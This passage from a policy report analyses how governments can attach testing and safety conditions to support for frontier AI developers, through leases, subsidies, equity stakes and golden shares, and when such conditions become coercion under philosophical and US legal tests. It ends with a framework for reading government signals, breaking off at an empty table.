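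The Energy Department's documents for individual sites are mostly about money and electricity. At Idaho National Laboratory, it wanted rent mainly in cash, for an operating period of ten years or more, and required the tenant to pay for dismantling the site afterwards (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, 2025). The department favoured projects that came with new nuclear power. Applicants could choose to offer the government computing time. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the department planned to judge proposals on their technology, finances and permitting plans (Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025).

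In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced a data centre project on the site of a former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, four months after a similar one in Ohio. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes more than $100 billion of private investment in a 1.8-gigawatt campus, with two gigawatts of new gas-fired generation. The companies plan to build more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs and send the excess power to the regional grid. The announcement contains no condition on the AI models that will run there, though the lease could include terms that the department hasn't publicised.

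A condition on models would be awkward to add at Paducah because Brookfield, which will develop and run the campus, is an investment firm. In July it was still talking to possible users of the space, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The government would have to write the condition into Brookfield's lease and require Brookfield to pass it on to its tenants, much as flow-down works in procurement. Brookfield would have good reason to resist, since every extra condition could put off a tenant. The department also doesn't expect construction to finish until 2031, so the government would wait years for leverage over a frontier developer.

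The government has more room to set conditions at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In July 2026 it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre there, but stressed that this was not a final award, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. Officials could still ask for model testing or weight security before they sign.

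### Computing power and public money in other countries

Other governments more often subsidise the computing power itself, usually for domestic companies that are trying to catch up with American developers.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. It pays part of the cost when start-ups, researchers and other approved users rent advanced chips from private cloud companies. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a large model from scratch and gave the company the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. In exchange, Sarvam was to build the model in India and make it work well in Indian languages. The mission supports safety research separately, and safety does not appear to be a general condition of the chip subsidy.

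South Korea's contest for a "sovereign" model shows all four parts of conditional support unusually clearly. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to receive chips, data and other help. Their models had to reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones, and the ministry planned to review the teams about every six months and cut the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, neither of them for safety reasons. Naver's model had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the requirement that teams develop their own technology.

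European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in Dublin in November 2026 that the EU plans seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Private consortia are to build them with some public funding, and the public funders are to get computing time in return. Developers that train models there will have to comply with the AI Act, but the Act also applies to models trained elsewhere if they are sold in Europe.

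Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible investment in British data centres, use of its models in public services, and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. Safety is therefore part of the arrangement, but the memorandums are not legally binding. They include the first two parts of conditional support but hardly any of the last two.

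China combines national investment with local subsidies. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Cities including Shanghai also give AI companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those with foreign chips. China regulates the content and safety of public AI services through separate registration rules, which apply with or without a subsidy.

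| Programme | Benefit | What recipients must do | Is safety a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of January 2025 (revoked) | Federal sites, fast permits | Sign a testing agreement, secure model weights, buy clean power and American chips | Yes |
| US leases since July 2025 | Federal sites, possible financial aid | Pay rent and all costs; supply power at some sites | None announced |
| India's subsidised computing | Cheaper chips | Qualify as a user; model builders must serve Indian languages | Apparently not; a separate strand funds safety work |
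| South Korea's model contest | Chips, data and other help | Pass regular reviews and use their own technology | It did not decide the first cut |
| EU gigafactories | Public co-funding | Invest private money and share computing time | The AI Act applies anyway |
| UK memorandums | Closer work with government | Explore investment and share technical information | Yes, but not binding |
| China's vouchers and power discounts | Cheaper computing and electricity | Rent eligible computing or use Chinese chips | Separate registration rules |

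The lack of safety conditions makes some sense. A government that subsidises a company because it is behind won't want to slow it down, and a model some way behind the frontier is usually less dangerous than one at the frontier. But this reasoning gets weaker as the programmes succeed, and it's easier to write a testing condition into a grant at the start than to impose one on a national champion later.

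### The Intel stake

Public ownership is an unusual kind of support because the government gets an asset for its money. It may then rely on its rights as an owner instead of setting conditions, as in the Intel deal.

Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would invest $8.9 billion in its common stock, at $20.47 a share, for a 9.9% stake. The government used existing funds: $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act grants that it had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for the military.

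Intel received the grant money sooner and was released from most of its conditions. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, a filing for investors, the Commerce Department removed the project milestones, the sharing of cash flow, and any workforce requirements that the law did not impose. The deal also removed the government's right to reclaim, or share in profits from, $2.2 billion it had already paid. Intel still cannot use the money for dividends or share buybacks, expand chip production in certain countries or do joint research with certain foreign entities, and it may have to repay some or all of the money if it breaks these rules.

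The government has no board seat and no special right to information. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, it must vote with Intel's board, with a few exceptions. For example, it may vote as it likes on any proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, and these are probably the votes it cares about most.

The strongest condition in the deal concerns Intel's foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. If Intel's share of the foundry falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. The government's stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. If the $41 billion covers all 433 million shares, each was worth about $95. The right to buy 240.5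 million more at $20 would then be worth roughly $18 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Because the $20 price is fixed, the rise in Intel's share price has made the condition much harsher than it was when the two sides signed.

Intel warned its shareholders that courts or Congress might find the deal unauthorised, and that foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to a company partly owned by the US government. The second risk matters because Intel made 76% of its 2024 sales abroad. Mint counts 43 government deals since January 2025 that involve shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion in total, and reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deal structures untested.

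### The US Steel golden share

A golden share gives its holder special powers over a company, regardless of the size of the stake. In June 2025 Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel on condition that the US government received a golden share. It is a single preferred share that pays nothing and that the government cannot sell, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath. It lets the president appoint one independent director and block certain decisions, including cuts to Nippon's promised investment, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, by the law firm Weil.

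Within three months, the government had used the share to change a company decision. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, but it reversed the decision after Trump intervened (Paoli (2025), *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). The White House said it had acted "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics (2025), so Trump didn't have to use the veto formally. In November he appointed a Commerce Department official to oversee the company, writing in a letter that the government "must closely monitor" its compliance (Trump (2025)).

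The size of a public stake is a poor guide to how much control comes with it. The government owns almost a tenth of Intel but has promised to vote with the board. It owns nothing of financial value in US Steel, yet it can stop the company from idling a plant.

Trump, or someone he chooses, controls the powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments control them under any other president, according to company filings described by PublicSource.

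A golden share in a frontier AI developer could give a government a say over decisions such as releasing a model, moving weights abroad or selling the company. A single clause would be enough to let the government delay a release by 30 days. No government is known to have asked a frontier developer for such a share. A government could probably get one most easily when a developer needed approval for a foreign investor, since the US Steel share came out of a review of a foreign takeover.

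### OpenAI's offer of 5%

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Trump told reporters in June that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026).

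On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that the stake OpenAI had discussed giving the US government was 5%. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that was worth $42.6 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). An equal share of Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion. Altman wanted the other leading developers to contribute 5% each to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents (Outlook Business, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*). Anthropic has proposed its own public wealth fund and a "digital dividend", but a source told Reuters that it had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

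No deal has followed. When *TIME* asked Trump around the beginning of October about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The plan may need an act of Congress. OpenAI's valuation has meanwhile risen. The company raised about $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), so a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion.

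The offer reverses the usual arrangement because the company would provide the benefit, and the government hasn't said what it would do in return. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure in Washington. That may be part of the reason, but Altman raised the idea more than a year before the June export controls and the arrangements around GPT-5.6, so they can't have been the original motive.

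Americans would get little from the stake at first. If a fund held $62.5 billion of OpenAI shares and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million residents would receive around $7 a year. OpenAI pays no dividend that could cover this, so the fund would have to sell shares. The payment would become noticeable only if OpenAI's value rose many times over, and the plan is meant to share that gain.

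A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, giving the government half of the voting shares in major AI companies through a $7 trillion fund, according to SAN. The bill had not had a committee hearing by July. Instead of being a minor investor, as it would be with 5%, the government could probably decide who runs a company, and the conflict between its roles would be much more serious.

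### Owner and regulator

Critics of these plans warn that the government would be both a shareholder in AI companies and their regulator, Thubron reports. For example, a government that owned 5% of OpenAI might have to decide whether to hold back a new model for 30 days. If the delay led investors to cut OpenAI's value by 1%, or $12.5 billion, the government's stake would lose $625 million on paper.

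That loss is tiny next to the federal budget, and the officials who test models would not bear it personally, so the financial incentive alone is a weak reason to expect lenient treatment. A president who boasts about the value of the government's shares, or whose voters receive an annual payment from them, has a stronger incentive to be lenient. Trump said in May that he should have asked for more of Intel, according to Avcioglu.

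Owning shares in only some of the companies creates a more serious problem. An export order against Anthropic could raise the value of a stake in OpenAI, since some of Anthropic's customers would switch. Officials might have good reasons for the order, but Anthropic would have good reason to doubt their motives. Altman's plan for equal stakes would remove much of that problem among the largest American developers. Small or open-source developers outside the fund would still face it, because they would be competing with companies that the government partly owned.

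Intel described the same conflict from the company's side when it warned investors that the government's shareholding, together with its "substantial additional powers" over the laws affecting Intel, might limit the company's freedom to make deals that would benefit other shareholders. The managers of an AI developer could similarly find it hard to tell whether an official was speaking to them as an investor or as a regulator.

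The case for public stakes is that taxpayers who share the risks should also share the gains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the government should get equity for the CHIPS Act money it had promised to Intel, SAN reports. The result so far supports him, as the government has a paper gain of around $32 billion on Intel from money it had already awarded as grants. AI adds another argument, because a technology that replaces workers could concentrate wealth among its owners.

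That is a good argument for sharing gains, but the government can do so without owning shares. Intel's original grant already entitled the government to part of the cash flow above set thresholds, and the equity deal abolished that right. The federal corporate income tax also takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, a bigger claim than 5% of the shares. The best argument for ownership is that a fast-growing AI developer can become enormously valuable while still making losses and paying little tax. Shares would capture some of that growth earlier, although the public would also bear the loss if the valuations turned out to be a bubble.

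Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the government had failed to secure the CHIPS Act's worker protections in the Intel deal, and the filings confirm that the department gave up workforce conditions when it took shares. A government could give up testing terms for AI in the same way if it treated a 5% stake as a substitute for them. A passive shareholder cannot demand to see an unreleased model, so a government that wanted access would still need a testing condition.

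Careful design could reduce the conflict. A fund with its own managers could hold non-voting shares in every developer above a certain size, and a statute could bar its officials from licensing and testing decisions. The current portfolio has none of these safeguards. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the *Wall Street Journal* in the article republished by Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

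### What it would cost to buy a 30-day delay

A government could offer support to a developer that agreed to wait 30 days before releasing each major model. The amount of support needed depends mostly on how much longer the developer would wait than it would have anyway, and on whether competitors have to wait too.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million a day, a little over half of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It expects a new model to add $20 million a day, half of which would be profit after computing costs. Each day of delay therefore costs it $10 million in profit.

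| Illustrative case | Calculation | Smallest benefit the developer should accept |
|---|---|---|
| The developer planned 20 days of its own tests, which can run at the same time | 10 extra days × $10 million | $100 million |
| All 30 days are extra, and no customers leave | 30 × $10 million | $300 million |
| All 30 days are extra, and customers worth 5% of existing revenue leave for a year | $300 million + (365 × $5 million × 50%) | About $1.2 billion |

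The third case costs about four times as much as the second, entirely because rivals didn't have to wait. If every major developer accepted the same condition, customers would have no better alternative and the cost would fall back towards $300 million. A programme open to all developers is therefore much cheaper per company than a special deal with one of them.

The benefit also has to match how often the condition applies. Suppose a federal site lets the developer open a data centre six months early and earn an extra $3 million a day in profit, or about $540 million in total. That would more than cover one delay in the second case. But if the lease ran for ten years and the developer released two major models a year, it should refuse, because the 20 delays would cost it $6 billion. It might accept if the condition covered only an exceptionally capable model every other year and testers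 worked alongside its own staff, because five delays at $100 million each would cost $500 million. The real calculation would be harder, since future profits are worth less than present ones and the developer can't know how many covered models it will build.

A developer that accepts the deal may still break it later. Once the data centre is running, the developer will compare the cost of waiting with the penalty for releasing early. If the only penalty is repaying a $200 million grant, it should wait in the first case and release early in the second. Ending the lease would be a much bigger penalty, but officials would probably hesitate to close a working data centre over a few days' delay, and the developer would know that. A daily charge would work better. At $15 million for each day of early release, the developer would lose less by waiting in the first two cases. In the third, the charge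 would have to exceed $40 million a day.

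## When a condition becomes coercion

A company that turns down a subsidy loses the money and otherwise carries on as before. When Anthropic turned down a contract term in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban that reached its private customers. Many people would call that ban coercive but not the withholding of a subsidy, although in both cases the government attached a consequence to the company's choice. The difference matters because US courts strike down some coercive conditions, and because a company's promise means less if it had no real choice.

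### Offers, threats and baselines

The modern debate began with the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who published his article "Coercion" in 1969. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies it, an official coerces a company into dropping a policy when all of these are true:

1. The official wants to stop the company from keeping the policy.
2. The official tells the company that keeping it will bring a consequence that makes keeping it less attractive than dropping it.
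3. The company believes this.
4. The company drops the policy, partly to avoid the consequence.

The list also fits ordinary trade, since a shop that won't hand over a laptop without payment attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. Nozick therefore had to separate threats from offers. Refusing a threat leaves you worse off than some baseline, while refusing an offer does not. A shopper who walks away still has her money, but a victim who refuses a robber may lose his life, which he would otherwise have kept.

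Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and moral baselines. They lead to different conclusions in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline but a threat relative to the moral one, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

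Nozick's rule of judging a proposal against the baseline its recipient prefers works badly for government contracts. Suppose an agency has renewed a developer's contract every year and now says it will stop unless the developer changes a term. The developer has no right to another year, but it expected one and would prefer that baseline. Under the rule, the agency is making a threat, and so is any regular customer who says it will stop buying unless the supplier offers better terms.

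Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relied on the moral baseline instead. A proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than it has a right to be and it has no reasonable alternative to accepting, Wertheimer argued. An employer who threatens to fire a worker for not doing the job doesn't coerce the worker, whereas one who threatens to fire a worker for refusing sex does. This account seems better for contracts, but it moves the dispute to what a company has a right to. A developer has no right to the government's business, but it plausibly has a right to sell to willing private customers unless a law forbids it, and a right not to be officially punished for its opinions.

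Other philosophers leave rights out of the definition of coercion. They point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, and is right to do so. This definition fits governments well, because every law with a penalty is coercive under it, so the argument is about whether the coercion is justified.

David Zimmerman thought that even an offer can coerce. In his example, an employer offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than starvation, but the employer is the reason the person has no better option. The Commerce Department's terms for lifting its June export controls on Anthropic had some of this character. They left the company clearly better off than it was on 29 June but clearly worse off than on 11 June, before the department had acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy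 suggests that in such cases the coercion lies in blocking the alternatives, not in the offer, which seems right. Whether Anthropic's commitments were coerced then depends on whether the export order was justified.

### Four Supreme Court cases

The US Supreme Court has limited particular kinds of government pressure, mostly to protect free speech and the independence of the states, but constitutional law has no general ban on coercive conditions.

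In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing an existing contract in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and had publicly criticised its commissioners over landfill charges and breaches of the state's open meetings law. In 1991 they voted two to one to end his contract. Under the ruling, a contractor must show that his speech motivated the decision. The government can still win if it shows that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a contractor outweigh his interest in speaking. The Court left open whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection.

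A developer that loses its contract after publicly attacking the Pentagon's surveillance plans has a possible claim. The claim is much weaker if the developer only refused a contract term quietly, because turning down a term is not obviously speech. This is why the courts in the two Anthropic cases examined Hegseth's motive so closely.

In 2003 Congress set aside billions of dollars for groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they also had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Some groups wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes. The Supreme Court struck down the required policy in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the leading ruling on funding conditions that reach beyond the programme. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not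 use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The required policy did this because a group cannot profess one belief while spending federal money and another on its own time.

Chief Justice John Roberts admitted in the opinion that this line is "hardly clear". The government can probably require an AI model that an agency buys to answer neutrally. Requiring the developer to make its public chatbot neutral too, or to endorse the government's views on AI safety, would be much harder to defend. However, in 2020 the Supreme Court allowed the government to impose the same policy on the groups' foreign affiliates, because foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. A foreign developer without an American company would presumably be unprotected too.

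A funding condition can become coercive when the threatened loss is too large to refuse. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 told states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes below 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose both its existing Medicaid money and the new money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, Roberts (2012) called this "a gun to the head", because the existing funds made up more than 10% of an average state's budget. He contrasted it with a 1987 case in which South Dakota risked 5% of its highway money, less than half of one percent of its budget, by keeping a drinking age below 21. The Court let states refuse the expansion and keep their existing funding.

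Roberts declined to fix a line between pressure and compulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) notes that few federal programmes come close to Medicaid's size, so the ruling may affect few other grants. The ruling also rests on the states' standing as separate governments, which companies don't share. A developer could not win a case by citing it, but it is a rare example of judges deciding whether the money at stake was enough to turn pressure into compulsion.

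**Pressure through third parties.** Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that in 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that the Court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so the facts remained unproven.

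Under *Vullo*, a court asks whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The court can consider the official's wording and regulatory power, how the listener took the message, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Officials may still criticise and persuade.

The ruling also covers inducements. *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by one of the NRA's lawyers, excerpts the opinion, which treats "comply and I'll look the other way" like a threat to prosecute. Such an offer can be coercive even on a baseline account of coercion. Lloyd's had no right to escape penalties for real breaches, but it did have a right to enforcement that didn't depend on whom it insured. Some other accounts reach the same result by comparing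 such proposals to blackmail, in which someone threatens a lawful act, such as reporting a crime, to get something unrelated.

### Using purchases for unrelated aims

Statutes also limit what a president can demand from contractors. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to add a clause to federal contracts requiring contractors to have their whole workforce vaccinated against Covid-19. He relied on the Procurement Act, a law meant to make federal purchasing economical and efficient, and argued that healthier contractors would work more efficiently.

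Georgia and six other states sued over the contractor vaccine mandate, and in 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an injunction for them but narrowed its reach elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate* reports that the court read the Act as letting a president direct how officials carry out its specific provisions, but not as giving him extra power to pursue a general aim such as efficiency. The Fifth Circuit also ruled against the mandate in a similar case. Proskauer's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Injunction Preventing Enforcement of Contractor Vaccine Mandate* reports that the majority rejected the claimed link to efficient contracting and wanted clear permission from Congress for a power of such economic and political significance.

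The Fifth Circuit majority did not object to every social condition. It distinguished the vaccine mandate from earlier orders that made contractors check their employees' right to work or provide paid sick leave, because those orders governed employers' conduct, while the mandate governed employees' own healthcare decisions (Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Blocking Federal Contractor COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate*). Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President's Authority* notes that the Eleventh and D.C. Circuits also disagree about how far the Act extends, with the D.C. Circuit's reading more generous to presidents.

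On the stricter reading, a president could still require that the models agencies buy be secure and accurate, since those terms concern the product. He would have more trouble requiring every vendor to submit all its new models for 30 days of testing, including models it never sells to the government. But the rulings concern one statute and don't limit what Congress can authorise. The Pentagon also has other purchasing powers, including the exclusion statutes it used against Anthropic.

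### One request, four consequences

Suppose a developer forbids customers to use its model for mass surveillance, and the government asks it to drop that limit. The developer earns $10 billion a year. A government contract provides $100 million of this. Another $2 billion comes from companies that also work for the government, including $300 million for use in their government work. The developer refuses, and the government does one of the following:

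- (a) It lets the contract expire and buys from a rival.
- (b) It cancels the contract halfway through.
- (c) It cancels the contract and bars its contractors from using the product.
- (d) It restricts the product for everyone.

| Test | (a) Rival | (b) Cancellation | (c) Contractor ban | (d) General restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at risk | 1%, if the developer hoped for renewal | 1% | 4% if the ban covers only government work; 21% if it covers all work | Up to 100% |
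| Nozick | Threat if the developer expected renewal | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Wertheimer | Not coercive | Not coercive if the contract allows cancellation | Coercive if the ban exceeds the government's rights and the loss is too big to bear | Coercive unless the government has a right to restrict the product |
| *Umbehr* | Left open for new contracts | Unlawful if it punishes speech | Unlawful if it punishes speech | Unlawful if it punishes speech, with a much stricter test for the government |
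| *Open Society* | Term concerns the purchase | Term concerns the purchase | A total ban reaches beyond the purchase | Reaches beyond the purchase |
| *NFIB*, by analogy | Far below the 10% mark | Far below the 10% mark | Unclear at 4%; above the mark at 21% | Above the mark |
| *Vullo* | No third party | No third party | Applies if officials use contractors to punish speech | Applies if officials use customers or suppliers to punish speech |

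Nozick's test is the only one that classifies version (a) or (b) as a threat regardless of the government's motive, because it counts a disappointed expectation as an injury. Federal contracts normally let the agency cancel for its own convenience, so the developer knew the risk when it signed. Cancelling can still be unlawful if it punishes criticism, although the developer may struggle to prove that. An official who never mentions the criticism leaves much less evidence than the commissioners did in their quarrel with Umbehr.

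Version (c) contains two very different measures, a ban that covers only government work and a ban that covers everything the contractors do. The first is like a carmaker telling its suppliers not to use a certain brand of steel in its cars. The government can reasonably decide what software goes into its weapons, and the developer loses 4% of its revenue to buyers who are choosing what they buy. Under the second, the government uses its purchases to control sales in which it has no part, and coercion most plausibly begins there. The developer might survive a 21% loss, so Wertheimer could say that it has a reasonable alternative, but the contractors hardly have one, because each must choose between a useful tool and its largest customer.

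Version (d) is coercive on nearly every account, but so is a ban on a dangerous drug. Version (d) is hard to justify because the demand has nothing to do with the danger that would justify the penalty. Deleting a limit on surveillance won't make the model safer, so if it is safe enough to sell after the deletion, it was safe enough before. The restriction can only be a way to get the deletion, which is very close to the blackmail case. A government that said "fix this security flaw or we will restrict the product" would also be coercing the developer, but fixing the flaw would remove the reason for the restriction.

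### The designation, the testing scheme and equity

Hegseth's February announcement was the broad form of version (c). His formal designation under § 4713 is closer to the narrow form, so the charge of coercion is weaker, though the two courts disagreed about whether he was retaliating. Anthropic never gave in, and Nozick counts a threat as coercion only if it succeeds. On his account, Hegseth only attempted to coerce Anthropic, but he did coerce the customers that dropped Claude out of fear for their own contracts. The attempt matters more for policy than Nozick's account suggests, because other developers can see what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

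The voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 looks like an offer on paper, because a developer that declines keeps every right it had before. However, a developer could reasonably take Kessler's July reminder that BIS can restrict models as a threat, and the bureau's direct power over exports would support that reading under *Vullo*. But *Vullo* protects speech, and handing over a model for testing is not obviously speech, so a developer that officials had coerced could still lose in court.

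OpenAI itself suggested a government stake, so officials probably did not coerce the original offer, though later pressure could have made it harder to withdraw. Intel gave the government shares in exchange for unpaid grants. If officials had told Intel it would get the money only by giving up shares, that would have resembled Congress's threat to withhold promised Medicaid funds unless states accepted a new condition. But Intel also got easier terms, so the exchange may have been an ordinary bargain.

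### The government as an ordinary buyer

Justice Antonin Scalia gave the best-known defence of the government's freedom to choose its partners in his dissent in the Supreme Court's Open Society case. He described the required policy as a sensible way to pick partners who believed in the programme. A healthy eating campaign, he argued, needn't hire a society of gourmets that has nothing against healthy food but doesn't insist on it. Groups that disagreed could refuse the money and speak as freely as before. "Not every disadvantage is a coercion," he wrote. Applied to AI, his argument would be that a developer that limits how its models can be used has no right to a Pentagon contract, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund a supplier that won't do what they need.

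Scalia also thought legislatures could police favouritism better than judges. His *Umbehr* dissent cited thousands of pages of federal purchasing rules and competitive bidding laws in all 50 states, which make finer distinctions than a constitutional ban can. The majority replied that if so many governments already buy without political bias, a constitutional rule against it can't be much of a burden.

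Scalia's argument is convincing for versions (a) and (b), where the government really is a buyer. But he limited it to relevant conditions, writing that his principle wouldn't let the government bar defence contractors for refusing to oppose prostitution. That limit would not protect a developer from the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", because the demand concerns the product the Pentagon is buying, but it would count against a ban on contractors' private use of the product.

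Unlike other buyers, the government also makes the law. A bank that dislikes a developer's terms can take its business elsewhere, and a very large bank can press its suppliers to do the same. But neither can order the developer to supply the product under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth suggested he might, or stop its exports by letter. A private buyer that rejects the best product out of spite pays for the mistake itself, whereas an official who does so spends public money. The Supreme Court recognised part of this difference in *Umbehr*. It gave the county some deference as a contractor, but said that if the county had used its sovereign power to punish Umbehr's speech, it would have needed a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure.

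Officials can't defend a threat to use legal powers by saying that any customer may choose its supplier. When Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline, he combined a buyer's threat to leave with threats that only a government can make, and Anthropic had to weigh them together. This argument doesn't imply that the government must buy from anyone or accept a seller's limits.

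## How analysts read the signals

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, other developers had to guess whether he would do the same to them, and their customers had to guess whether a model they relied on would still be available the next month. The government kept its export letters confidential and most of its negotiations private, so they had to infer what officials intended from what officials did. A signal is an act or statement from which observers infer intentions in this way.

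A developer that thinks the Commerce Department was targeting only Anthropic in June can release its next model as planned, but one that thinks the department would restrict any model as capable as Fable 5 will talk to officials first.

### Why a signal has to cost something

In the spring President Trump said in a television interview that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that he expected good relations with the company, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). On 12 June his Commerce Department restricted the company's two newest models. Trump's remark was poor evidence of his plans because he could have made it just as easily whether or not he meant to leave Anthropic alone.

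The standard account of which signals are better evidence of intent comes from the study of war and diplomacy. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment that will hurt them later if they back down, such as a public threat that voters will punish them for dropping.

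Suppose one administration wants to check frontier models before release and would pay up to $500 million a year to do it. Another only wants to look tough and would pay up to $100 million a year for that. If a serious testing programme costs $300 million a year, only the first will pay, so a developer that sees the programme knows which administration it faces. If the programme costs $50 million, both will pay and the developer learns nothing. A public pledge to block untested models costs nothing to make. But if a developer ignores the pledge, the administration has to carry it out or look weak, so an administration that is bluffing should avoid making the pledge.

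In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon left open why the logic against bluffing fails in some real cases. One possible reason, at least for governments and AI companies, is that the model treats each state as a single leader, while in Washington the official who makes a threat may not be the one who decides whether to carry it out.

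Slantchev, another scholar of military coercion, objects that a single act, such as mobilising an army, can both sink costs and tie hands. The designation of Anthropic probably did both. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had praised, and he broke with the company so publicly that a reversal would embarrass him.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It gives public commitments to test models as an example of tying hands, and testing facilities as an example of sunk costs. It also covers instalment costs, which a government bears over time, such as continued verification of AI systems, and reducible costs, which it bears up front but may later recover. CSET warns that signals can be noisy or unintended, and that observers who don't know the context may misread them.

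The theory has to be applied carefully when a government acts against its own companies, because it requires the sender to bear the loss. A country that mobilises its army spends heavily to do so. The June export letter deprived Anthropic of every customer for two models, but the government lost far less. Such an act shows that officials can hurt a company, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would give up to get their way.

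### Four questions to ask

The theory and its gaps suggest four questions about any signal.

1. What did it cost the government? This is the test of sunk costs, and it leaves out whatever the target lost.
2. How easily can the government reverse it? Officials who can undo an act by letter haven't tied their hands.
3. Do other agencies act consistently with it? If they don't, the act may show only what one department wants.
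4. Who gains if people believe it? Officials may want to look tougher or friendlier than they are, and outsiders who interpret the signal have interests too.

| Act in 2026 | Cost to the government | Ease of reversal | Other agencies | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
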